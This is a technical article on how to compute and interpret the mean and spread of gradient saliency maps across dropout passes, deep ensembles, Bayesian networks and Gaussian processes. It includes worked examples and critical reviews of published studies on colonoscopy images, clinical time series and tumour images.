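# The mean and variance of gradient saliency maps over stochastic models

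## The saliency map of one network, and the mean and variance over many

A saliency map scores each feature of a neural network's input, such as a pixel of an image or a column of a table, by how strongly the network's output depends on it. The usual method takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Developers use these maps to debug models, and doctors can use them to see which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation.

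An ordinary trained network always yields the same map for a given input. But a different random start or a slightly different training set would have produced other weights and possibly another map. The taxonomy in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this among the field's open problems: the model is a sample from a learning algorithm, so the attribution should plausibly carry some uncertainty from training.

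Stochastic models offer a way to compute that uncertainty. They yield a sample of functions instead of a single one, and each function has its own saliency map for the same input. For each feature, the average across these maps is the mean saliency, and the variance or standard deviation is the saliency spread. The spread is harder to interpret than to compute, because a large value can come from real disagreement between plausible models or from attribution noise, which is variation in the maps that reflects no meaningful difference between the models.

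### The gradient of one network

Let f(x) be one output of a network for an input x with features x₁ to xₙ. The input gradient of feature i is the partial derivative gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ alone changes slightly. For the linear function f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradients are the coefficients, 3 and −2, at every input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this idea to image classifiers. A class score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, but near any given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradients. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. To produce a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient among the colour channels of each pixel, then averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

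The output f is usually the raw score of a class, before a softmax or sigmoid function turns it into a probability. In *BayesGrad*, Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018) computed saliency maps for molecules and got worse maps when they took the gradient after the sigmoid, because the sigmoid shrinks the gradient.

Raw gradients tend to look noisy, and part of the reason may lie in the function the network computes. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to see and plotted the gradient with respect to one pixel along the way. The gradient swung widely, even though the classifier labelled every image on the path correctly. Networks of this kind consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off. To reduce these fluctuations,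 Smilkov and colleagues averaged the maps of many noisy copies of the input. An average over a stochastic model instead keeps the input fixed and varies the network.

A gradient can also vanish where the feature plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ (a black image, for instance) to the input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

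IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the path approximate the integral. Like plain gradients, integrated gradients are linear in the network, so the map of a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their maps.

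Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass instead. The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active in the forward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) added the condition that the backward signal itself be positive, and set everything else to zero. For f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂) at the point (1, 1), the gradient is (3, −2), while guided backpropagation returns (3, 0), so the feature that lowers the output is missing from the map. The resulting pictures are sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues note that the method does not compute a true gradient.

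### Where the T functions come from

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout sets random units to zero at each training step, originally to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at test time. Each forward pass then draws a new mask, with a zero or a one for each unit, and runs a thinned network without the zeroed units. The mean of the outputs from T passes is the prediction, and their variance is part of the estimate of its uncertainty. For saliency, the backward pass has to use the same mask as the forward pass, as in training, so that each gradient belongs to the thinned network that produced the output.

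Gal and Ghahramani derived that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference. Under this interpretation, the thinned networks are draws from an approximate posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell questioned this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They argued that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, and that a dropout rate doesn't if it wasn't tuned on that data. They thought it more plausible to view dropout as an average over many networks with shared weights. Their objection matters for saliency because the dropout rate helps determine how much the thinned networks differ, and therefore how much their saliency maps vary.

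Their own proposal was the deep ensemble, a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained separately on the full training set from its own random start and with the examples in its own random order. They recommend five networks by default. They also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, the classical way to make ensemble members differ, but performance got worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Because the networks in a standard deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, the spread of their saliency maps reflects the randomness of training but not the variation that a newly collected dataset would bring.

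A network with Bayesian weights defines a distribution over functions. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) replaces each weight with a normal distribution and trains its mean μ and standard deviation σ, which doubles the number of parameters. The training objective rewards fit to the data and penalises distance from a fixed prior distribution. Sampling a network means drawing a standard normal number ε for every weight and setting the weight to μ + σε. Each sample is a complete network with its own output and gradients, and drawing more samples requires no further training.

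All of these methods are meant to capture model uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty), which is uncertainty about which function is right given limited data. But they sample from different distributions, so their spreads may not agree. The choice between them often depends on how much compute they need. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses dropout and its variant DropConnect, which zeroes weights instead of units, because deep ensembles take a lot of compute to train.

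### From T maps to a mean and a spread

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, set out the computation as a pipeline that accepts any of these stochastic models and any gradient-based saliency method. In outline:

1. Fix the input x.
2. Fix the output unit whose gradient to take. This needs a rule when the sampled models disagree on the predicted class.
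3. For each t from 1 to T, draw a dropout mask or a set of weights, or take the next member of the ensemble. Run the model forward on x, and compute its map g(t) with the chosen saliency method.
4. For each feature i separately, summarise the T values gᵢ(1), …, gᵢ(T).

The summaries are

- the mean, mᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ gᵢ(t)
- the variance, vᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ (gᵢ(t) − mᵢ)²
- the standard deviation, sᵢ = √vᵢ
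- the coefficient of variation, cᵢ = sᵢ/mᵢ

For an image, the mean and standard deviation of the saliency maps are images of the same size. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro regard a feature with a high mean and a low standard deviation as more likely to have influenced the output. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) calls the spread of the maps explanation uncertainty. The paper distinguishes explanation uncertainty from uncertainty attribution, which maps how much each feature contributes to the prediction's uncertainty.

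Both papers omit the square root from the formula for the standard deviation, so the quantity they label as a standard deviation is a variance. An implementation needs the root, because without it the coefficient of variation depends on the scale of the output. For example, multiplying all scores by ten would multiply the coefficient by ten.

### Four models and three features

Suppose four sampled models give the following gradients for one input with three features.

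| Feature | Gradients | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Mean of absolute values | Standard deviation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 1.0 | 0.071 |
| B | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.02, 0, 0.02, 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A is the easy case. All four models respond to it about equally, and every summary reflects that.

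Every model relies on B about as strongly as on A, but a higher value of B raises the output in two models and lowers it in the other two, so B's signed mean is zero. This is correct for the average of the four functions, since the mean gradient is the gradient of the mean output, but it describes none of the four models. Someone who saw only the mean map would think B was irrelevant. Taking absolute values first gives B a mean of 1, as high as A's, and no spread. B then looks steadier than A, and neither the mean map nor the variance map shows that the sign of its effect differs between models. Computing both means helps, because the mean of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the mean only when no two models give opposite signs. A gap between the two therefore reveals a feature like B.

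Whether to use signed gradients or their absolute values depends on whether the sign carries meaning. Smilkov and colleagues found signed gradients informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They found absolute values clearer for photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign. They compared maps of a single network, but the choice matters more when averaging over models, because opposite signs cancel.

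BayesGrad, the method of Akita and colleagues, takes the length of the gradient vector for each atom of a molecule, which is unsigned, and averages it over 100 dropout passes. To test it, they trained 30 networks to detect pyridine, a ring-shaped group of atoms, so that they knew which atoms should score highly. They trained each network on a different random subset of 1,000 compounds and measured how well the scores ranked ring atoms above the others by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.544 for BayesGrad, 0.514 for averaging over noisy inputs and 0.506 for the plain gradient. Combining dropout with input noise gave 0.536, no better than dropout alone. This is decent evidence that an unsigned mean over models helps to locate relevant features when data are scarce, but it comes from a single artificial task. BayesGrad does not use the variance.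 When predicting solubility, they switched to signed scores, which show whether a group raises or lowers the prediction. These maps mostly agreed with textbook chemistry, with positive scores for an amine group and negative ones for benzene rings.

Guided backpropagation would turn B's two negative gradients into zeros if they came from a ReLU unit with a negative weight on the output. B's values would then be 1, 0, 1, 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, as if half the models ignored B.

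C hardly matters to any model. Its mean is a hundredth of A's, and its standard deviation is the smallest in the table. Yet its coefficient of variation is 1, about fourteen times that of A, because dividing by such a small mean magnifies even a small spread. B's coefficient is undefined because its mean is zero, and with a mean of 0.001 it would be about 1,000. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro propose the coefficient to merge the mean and its uncertainty into one map. It works for features with a clearly non-zero mean. In an image, where a large share of the pixels may resemble C, it is safer to use the coefficient only where the mean exceeds some threshold.

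None of these summaries shows how the gradients for different features vary together across models. Suppose two features always have the same value, and one model uses only the first while another uses only the second. The models' gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the gradient for each feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This suggests that the models disagree a good deal, although they give the same prediction on every input that can occur. Only the covariance between the two features' gradients, here −0.25, would show that one feature substitutes for the other.

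### What more samples change

If the T models are independent draws, the standard error of a feature's mean saliency is about s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the feature's gradient across models. For a feature with s = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16 with 10 models and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many models. As T grows, the estimated standard deviation settles at 0.5, because it measures how much the models differ, which does not depend on how many are drawn.

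The standard deviation of a saliency map over a stochastic model measures how far the map of a single sampled model may lie from the mean map. Dividing it by the square root of the number of sampled models gives the standard error, which measures how precisely the mean map is known. The two are easy to confuse, and Eurachem's leaflet for analysts, *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, explains when to divide and when not to. In the pyridine experiment, the plain gradient's score had a standard deviation of 0.044 across the 30 networks. This is larger than BayesGrad's advantage of 0.038, so a single network could easily have given the opposite result. The standard error of the average over the 30 networks is only about 0.008, and the advantage is substantial compared with that.

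The estimate of the spread has a large error when there are few samples. For normally distributed values, the error in the estimated standard deviation is about 36% with 5 samples, the default size of a deep ensemble, 24% with 10, and 10% with 50. The error is larger for heavy-tailed gradients. Dividing by T, as in the formulas above, also biases the variance estimate. On average it gives (T − 1)/T of the true variance, which is 20% too low for five models and 1% too low for a hundred. Dividing by T − 1 instead removes this bias.

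In a map with many features, these errors can look like structure. Suppose the true standard deviation were the same at each of the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, with normally distributed gradients and T = 10. The formulas above, which divide by T, would still give an estimate more than 1.67 times the true value at about one pixel in a thousand, and an estimate below 0.34 times the true value at about one in a thousand. About fifty pixels would therefore stand out at each end of the scale by chance. Dropout passes and weight draws take little enough compute to run by the hundred, which largely removes the problem, but for a deep ensemble each additional map requires another full training run.

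## Gaussian processes, where the uncertainty of the gradient is known exactly

The mean and spread of a Gaussian process's saliency map can be computed from a formula, without the sampling error that comes from estimating them with a finite number of sampled neural networks. The formula also shows what the spread depends on, which is hard to see in a neural network.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A mean function, here zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), specify it completely. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

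k(x, x′) = a² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where a² is the variance of f(x) before any data and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function tends to change.

### The posterior of the gradient

Suppose the data are n inputs with outputs y, each with independent normal noise of variance σ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k(x) the column of kernel values between x and each of them, and M = (K + σ²I)⁻¹. Given the data, f is again a Gaussian process, with

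- mean: k(x)ᵀ M y
- variance: k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ M k(x)

A slope is the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x))/h as h shrinks, and each of these quotients is a difference of two jointly normal values. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, prove that the limit is normal too if the kernel is twice continuously differentiable. The gradient at x therefore has

- mean of ∂f/∂xᵢ: (∂k(x)/∂xᵢ)ᵀ M y
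- covariance of ∂f/∂xᵢ and ∂f/∂xⱼ: ∂²k(x, x′)/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ at x′ = x, minus (∂k(x)/∂xᵢ)ᵀ M (∂k(x)/∂xⱼ)

The first line is the mean saliency of feature i. When i = j, the second line is the saliency spread of feature i, expressed as a variance. When i ≠ j, it is the covariance between the gradients of features i and j, which separate maps of mean and variance omit.

The computation needs observations of f but not of its slope. *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that the step that takes the most computation, finding the matrix inverse M, is already required for prediction. In *Optimal plug-in Gaussian processes for modelling derivatives*, Liu and Li (2022) proved that, for certain classes of smooth functions, the posterior of the derivative converges to the true derivative at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor,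 with the same kernel settings that suit the function itself. Statisticians had long suspected that differentiating the posterior was a poor way to estimate slopes.

The outputs y appear in the mean of the gradient but not in its covariance, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the saliency spread depends on where the inputs lie but not on the outputs measured there. *The Behavior and Convergence of Local Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses this to choose new inputs that will reduce the uncertainty of the gradient, without first measuring their outputs.

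### One observation

Take a single input feature, a kernel with a = ℓ = 1, and one noise-free observation, y = 1 at x = 0. Then K = 1 and k(x) = exp(−x²/2), and the formulas reduce to

- prediction: mean exp(−x²/2), variance 1 − exp(−x²)
- gradient: mean −x exp(−x²/2), variance 1 − x² exp(−x²)

| x | Prediction mean | Prediction variance | Gradient mean | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
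| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.632 | −0.607 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 | −0.033 | 0.9989 |

At x = 0 the prediction is certain, while the gradient has a variance of 1, exactly as before any data. Every function in the posterior passes through the point (0, 1), but about a third of them do so with a slope steeper than 1 in one direction or the other. The kernel is flat at its peak, so the value of the function at a point has zero covariance with its slope there. A low prediction variance is therefore no evidence that the saliency map is reliable. (The gradient of the prediction variance, 2x exp(−x²), is a different quantity and is zero at x = 0.)

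The gradient is least uncertain at x = 1 and x = −1, one length scale away from the observation. A low function value at x = 1 would suggest that the function is falling there, and a high value would suggest that it is falling less steeply or rising. At x = 3 the observation has almost no influence, and both variances are close to 1 again.

A second observation close to the first leaves little uncertainty about the slope. With noise-free observations at 0 and h, the gradient variance at 0 is 1 − h²/(exp(h²) − 1), or about h²/2 for small h. With h = 0.1 it falls from 1 to 0.005. If the second value is 1.05, the mean slope at 0 is 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 of the straight line through the two points, because under this kernel the expected curve bends back towards zero. Observations on both sides, at −0.1 and 0.1, reduce the variance to 0.00002.

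Noise undoes much of this. If the observations at −0.1 and 0.1 have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient variance at 0 is 0.34. Moving them to −0.5 and 0.5 lowers it to 0.035, because the same noise distorts a slope less over a longer distance. A bound in *NeST-BO* (2025), a method for optimising functions that are expensive to evaluate, also has a spacing term, proportional to h⁴, and a noise term, which shrinks as observations accumulate at fixed spacing.

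Observing a function at n points can reduce the uncertainty of its gradient in at most n independent directions, because conditioning on the data subtracts a matrix of rank at most n from the prior covariance. With a squared-exponential kernel and 1,000 training images of 224 × 224 grey pixels, at least 49,176 of the gradient's 50,176 independent directions would keep their full prior variance. This count does not carry over directly to neural networks, whose architecture builds in other assumptions, but it suggests why a model can predict well and still have a poorly determined pixel-level gradient.

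These numbers are exact only given the kernel. At x = 0 in the example, the gradient variance is a²/ℓ², so halving the length scale raises it from 1 to 4, although the prediction there stays certain. Practitioners usually fit the length scale to the data, often one per feature. The formulas then treat the fitted values as certain, and the gradient with respect to a feature with a long length scale has a small variance everywhere, even far from any data.

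### Attributions with error bars

Integrated gradients are also linear in the function, so they are normally distributed for a Gaussian process. *Integrated Gradient attribution for Gaussian Processes with non-Gaussian likelihoods* (2022) approximated the integral by summing gradients along the path from the baseline. Butler and colleagues derived the mean and variance of the integrated gradients in closed form for the squared-exponential kernel, including the version with one length scale per feature.

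The variance of integrated gradients behaves differently from that of the plain gradient. In the one-observation example with a baseline of 0, the integrated gradient is f(x) − f(0), because the attributions add up to the change in the output and there is only one feature. Its variance is 1 − exp(−x²), which is zero at x = 0, where the plain gradient's variance is at its maximum. With several features, an attribution has zero variance whenever the feature equals its baseline value, because the method multiplies by the difference between the two. A black pixel with a black baseline therefore has an attribution of zero with no variance, whatever the model has learned about that pixel.

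The spread of an attribution generally grows with the input's distance from the baseline. Butler and colleagues showed this on 500 simulated points, and saw a similar pattern in a model that predicts how long breast cancer patients stay free of disease from 30 measurements, with the average patient as the baseline. Larger attributions had larger uncertainty. This is partly arithmetic, because in a linear model the attribution is the weight times the distance from the baseline, so its mean and standard deviation grow in proportion and the coefficient of variation stays the same. A wide error bar on a measurement's attribution may therefore reflect only that the patient's measurement is far from average.

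Butler and colleagues also tested an approximate Gaussian process, built from random sine and cosine features, on wine quality data. Its attributions to alcohol content were often biased compared with those from the exact Gaussian process, though using more random features reduced the bias. An approximate posterior can shift the mean of an attribution as well as its spread.

*Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) presents a version of Shapley values for Gaussian processes. Shapley values divide a prediction among features by comparing the model with and without each one. According to the paper, its estimators may not work for Bayesian neural networks, where the explanations would no longer be Gaussian processes.

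### When the interval covers the truth

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability under the model. It also has meaning outside the model if it contains the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets, a property called coverage. Exact posterior formulas don't guarantee this, even for a Gaussian process. *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (2017) finds that intervals for the function itself tend to be too wide, so their coverage exceeds the nominal level.

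For neural networks, the main result comes from Jeremiah Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*. The aim was to find which features an outcome depends on at all. Liu measures the importance of feature j by its squared gradient, averaged over the n data points:

ψⱼ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ)²

The theory assumes that a ReLU network of the chosen size, with sparse and bounded weights, can represent the true function. It also assumes that the noise is normal with a known variance, that the number of features stays fixed as data accumulate, and that the network's width grows more slowly than √n. The posterior over functions must also concentrate around the true function.

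Liu's first theorem is that, under these assumptions, the posterior of the importance concentrates around its true value at least as fast as the posterior of the function does. This is a strong claim, because two functions can be close while their slopes differ. For example, three ReLU units can add to a function a bump that rises with slope 1 to a height of 0.01, then falls with slope -1 back to zero. On the interval from 0 to 1, the mean squared change is less than 0.000001 in the function but 0.02 in the slope.

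*Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees* (Deng, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that Liu co-wrote, rules out such cases by explicitly requiring that the mean squared slope of any function in the model be at most a constant times its mean squared value. No constant works for ever narrower tents. The paper covers models that are weighted sums of fixed features, such as the last layer of a trained network, and ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. One step of its proof wrongly bounds the difference of two squared norms by the squared norm of the difference, which fails for the numbers 2 and 1, since 4 − 1 is greater than (2 − 1)². A corrected bound still gives convergence, but guarantees only the square root of the stated rate.

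Coverage follows from a Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution and its credible intervals come to match classical confidence intervals. Liu first has to correct a bias. The expected square of a gradient is its squared mean plus its variance, so a feature can score as important merely because its gradient is uncertain. In the one-observation example, the squared mean and variance sum to exactly 1 at every x, the same as before the observation. Liu subtracts an estimate of this bias from ψⱼ and proves that the 95% intervals for the corrected importance cover the true value with probability approaching 95% as n grows. A further theorem extends this to all features jointly.

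The guarantee is weakest for irrelevant features, which are the ones a selection method has to exclude. The variance of the limiting normal distribution depends on the true gradient and is zero for a feature with no effect. The theorem then implies that the error shrinks faster than 1/√n, but it does not determine how wide the interval should be.

In simulations, Liu used networks with two layers of 50 units and sampled their weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm whose draws approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Five of the 25 to 200 features mattered. With more data, the importance error fell faster than the prediction error. The importance error fell more slowly when the true function lay outside the model class. The spread and shape of the posterior also approached the theoretical normal distribution. This supports the coverage theorem only indirectly, because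 Liu compared the posterior with its theoretical limit and did not count how often the intervals contained the true importance.

Liu then selected the features whose intervals excluded zero and compared this method with nine others by F1 score, which combines the share of selected features that are relevant with the share of relevant features found. With 200 candidate features, the interval method scored 0.84 from 250 observations and 0.92 from 500, while a permutation test on random forests scored 0.79 and 0.70. With 25 candidates and 250 observations, the interval method scored 0.90, and three other methods reached 1.00. The data came from a small neural network, which suits the theory's assumptions.

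### An average over the data is not a map

Liu's guarantee does not cover the saliency map of a single input. ψⱼ averages the squared gradient over the whole dataset, so its interval can be correct even if the gradient's spread is too small at some inputs and too large at others. Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature's importance can be well determined even when the direction of its effect on a particular patient's prediction is uncertain.

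A guarantee for a single input is harder to prove. Liu and Li note that much of the existing theory requires the quantity of interest to change little when the function changes little on average, a condition that the slope at a fixed point violates. *Supremum Norm Posterior Contraction and Credible Sets for Nonparametric Multivariate Regression* (2014) gives credible intervals for partial derivatives at a single point, but for models built from B-splines (smooth piecewise polynomials), which are much simpler than deep networks.

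Liu's theorems also concern the exact posterior. Liu notes that sampling from it can be infeasible for large datasets, and leaves open which faster methods would preserve the coverage. Dropout and deep ensembles sample from other distributions, so the theorems don't apply to the spread of their gradients, even after averaging over the data.

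## Dropout passes on colonoscopy images

Dropout has no coverage theorem, so the evidence for its saliency spread has to come from experiments. Some early ones used colonoscopy images, in which doctors look for polyps, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2018), in *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation*, trained two networks to label every pixel of an image as polyp or background. They expected most doctors to hesitate to base a diagnosis on these labels without knowing how uncertain the labels were and which parts of the image had influenced them.

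To estimate the uncertainty, they ran ten passes with dropout on and took the standard deviation of each pixel's prediction. To find the influential pixels, they used guided backpropagation, because it gives clear pictures and is simple to apply. They showed the results as separate maps. In one image, both networks found the polyp, but one also labelled part of a ridge in the colon as a polyp. Its predictions varied a lot along that ridge, and guided backpropagation also highlighted ridges of the colon. However, they did not measure the uncertainty of the guided backpropagation map itself.

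### Monte Carlo guided backpropagation

Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2019), in *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, argued that importance scores from a single backward pass, like a prediction from a single forward pass, come with no measure of confidence. Their method, Monte Carlo guided backpropagation, runs the network forward with a dropout rate of 0.5, then computes each pixel's gradient using the guided backpropagation rule. It does this ten times and takes the standard deviation of each pixel's ten gradients. (The formula in the paper gives the mean of the gradients, but the text describes the standard deviation.) With only ten passes, each standard deviation is a rough estimate.

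Their main dataset was EndoScene, which has 912 colonoscopy images from 36 patients. They trained on 547 images from 20 patients, tested on 182 images from 8 others, and used the rest for validation. They also tried the new method on images from a polyp detection challenge at the 2015 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. They compared three networks and used only the best, FCN-8, for the new method. On the EndoScene test set, the overlap between predicted and true polyps was 0.587 for FCN-8 and 0.522 and 0.516 for the other two. Overlap is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true polyp, divided by the number in at least one of them.

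FCN-8 has an encoder, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns them into a label for each pixel. Dropout acts only in the first of the decoder's three stages, so the encoder computes the same features in all ten passes. The saliency spread therefore doesn't include uncertainty about the encoder's weights. If the encoder has learned to respond to a misleading pattern, that mistake affects all ten passes.

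Wickstrøm and colleagues discuss three images in detail. In their maps, green marks pixels that are important with high certainty, and red marks pixels whose importance is uncertain.

- In a MICCAI image, the network outlined the polyp correctly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the polyp and a region at the far left of the image. The importance of the polyp was certain, while that of the left-hand region was uncertain.
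- In an EndoScene image, the network was again correct, and the maps showed the same pattern, with a certain polyp and uncertain regions towards the left.
- In another MICCAI image, the network missed the polyp and labelled a large part of the colon as one. Guided backpropagation highlighted large regions, but none of them was important with high certainty.

The evidence for these importance maps is purely visual, and Wickstrøm and colleagues call the method "mostly a visual technique". They give no rule for when a pixel turns from green to red. They tested the uncertainty of the predictions numerically and found that precision fell as they included pixels with more uncertain labels, but they ran no such test on the importance maps. They could, for example, have covered the left-hand region in the first two images to see whether the network's output depended on it. In the failed case, the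 ordinary map of prediction uncertainty already showed uncertain regions, so it might have warned a doctor without the new map.

### Ten networks for clinical time series

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020) replaced dropout with a deep ensemble of ten networks. They wanted to know whether networks with different random initializations would highlight the same measurements, and to use any disagreement to make explanations more reliable.

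Their importance scores come from class activation mapping, which works on the last convolutional layer. If zₖₜ is the output of filter k at time step t, and wₖ is the weight from that filter to the class score, the relevance of the time step is

rₜ = max(0, Σₖ wₖ zₖₜ)

The weight wₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to zₖₜ, so the relevance score is a gradient times an activation, taken at the last convolutional layer instead of the input. They rescale each network's scores to between 0 and 1, then compute the mean and standard deviation across the ten networks at every time step. A filter then sets the mean relevance to zero wherever the standard deviation is at or above its average over the series.

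To check the scores against a known answer, they generated noisy waves of 250 time steps, each with a spike, and counted the nine steps at and immediately around the spike as relevant. The ten highest-scoring steps contained 76.5% of the relevant ones for a single network and 80.0% for the ensemble. They also measured how much the ten highest-scoring steps overlapped between models trained from different starting points. On recordings of heartbeats, some from patients with a heart attack, the overlap was 63% between single networks and 85% between ensembles.

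These results support the mean relevance. Averaging should increase the overlap, and would do so even if all the networks focused on the same wrong part of the input. The spike experiment is better evidence because it has a correct answer, but the improvement there is small.

The standard deviation is used only in the filter, which Wickstrøm and colleagues illustrate with two patients. For a patient with a heart attack, the mean map highlighted three parts of the heartbeat, and the filter left only a steep early rise that is associated with heart attacks. For a patient with an infection after surgery, the filter left only a rise in C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, around days 12 and 13. A late rise of this kind is typical of infected patients. Both results make medical sense, but the ensemble had classified both patients correctly. Wickstrøm and colleagues also did not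 measure whether the filter removes irrelevant steps more often than relevant ones.

The filter's threshold also depends on the standard deviations in the rest of the series. If the standard deviation were 0.01 at half the time steps and 0.02 at the other half, the filter would delete the second half, even though the networks' scores were nearly the same at every step. Steps that all ten networks score as zero have a standard deviation of zero, which lowers the threshold, so the filter deletes more of the relevant steps in a series with many of them.

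### A numerical test of the mean map

In *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, a paper on brain tumours posted in July 2025, Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also use dropout. They present their method as the first to build an estimate of risk into pixel attribution, although Monte Carlo guided backpropagation had appeared in 2019. They run ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.2, compute an importance map for each, and show the mean alongside the coefficient of variation. The approach works with any attribution method, and they tried five related to class activation mapping.

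They add a numerical test of the mean map, using a score called ADCC. It is high if the class score drops little when only the highlighted pixels remain, the map stays similar on that reduced image, and the map highlights little of the image. On microscope images of three tumour types, averaging raised the score of Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, from 76.6 to 77.7 with one network and from 29.3 to 48.0 with another. On everyday photographs, it rose from 67.9 to 72.4. Score-CAM, which masks parts of the image instead of using gradients, had the same score with and without dropout in all three tests.

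The evidence for the coefficient of variation is again a few pictures. Roddan and colleagues note that the coefficient is low where importance is high, and conclude that their method is precise. But the coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it would be low there even if the standard deviation were the same at every pixel.

They acknowledge doubts about whether dropout approximates Bayesian inference, but consider them irrelevant to estimating risk, by which they mean uncalibrated variation in the predictions. This fairly describes what they compute. But they also want surgeons to use the map to decide which areas to trust, and for that the variation has to reflect something about what the model has learned.

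### Do dropout passes sample a posterior?

Gal and Ghahramani's interpretation of dropout as approximate Bayesian inference would supply that connection. If the passes were draws from a posterior, their spread would measure model uncertainty and shrink as the training data grew. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) showed that the spread need not shrink. Training minimises the average loss per example plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every example 100 times leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the distribution of the dropout passes don't change either. Bayesian inference that counted the copies as new observations would give a much narrower posterior. The result assumes a fixed penalty. In the Bayesian derivation the penalty shrinks as data accumulate, which can change the weights, but Lakshminarayanan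 and colleagues' objection to an untuned dropout rate still applies.

*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, by Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), works out the variance for a model whose output is a sum of K weights, with dropout acting on each. If the weights are equal, the dropout rate is p and the training values have mean ȳ, the variance across passes is

K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K − Kp + p)²

The formula contains neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the data. If the least-squares slope replaces ȳ, the same formula gives the variance of the gradient in a linear model with one input, f(x) = x Σₖ dₖwₖ, where dₖ is the dropout mask. With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5.

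Verdoja and Kyrki then trained this model on 3,200 values with a standard deviation of 1, and again with a standard deviation of 10. The noisier data increased the standard error of the mean tenfold, from 0.018 to 0.18. But at a dropout rate of 0.2, the standard deviation across passes rose only from 0.24 to 0.28.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object that dropout allows only a finite set of functions. A model with ten weights has 1,024 possible masks, and if none of them gives the true function, dropout assigns it zero probability. A deep ensemble is also a finite set and can still have a reasonable mean and spread, so this objection is less serious than it sounds. More seriously, they argue that the masks determine where these functions lie relative to one another, regardless of the true posterior.

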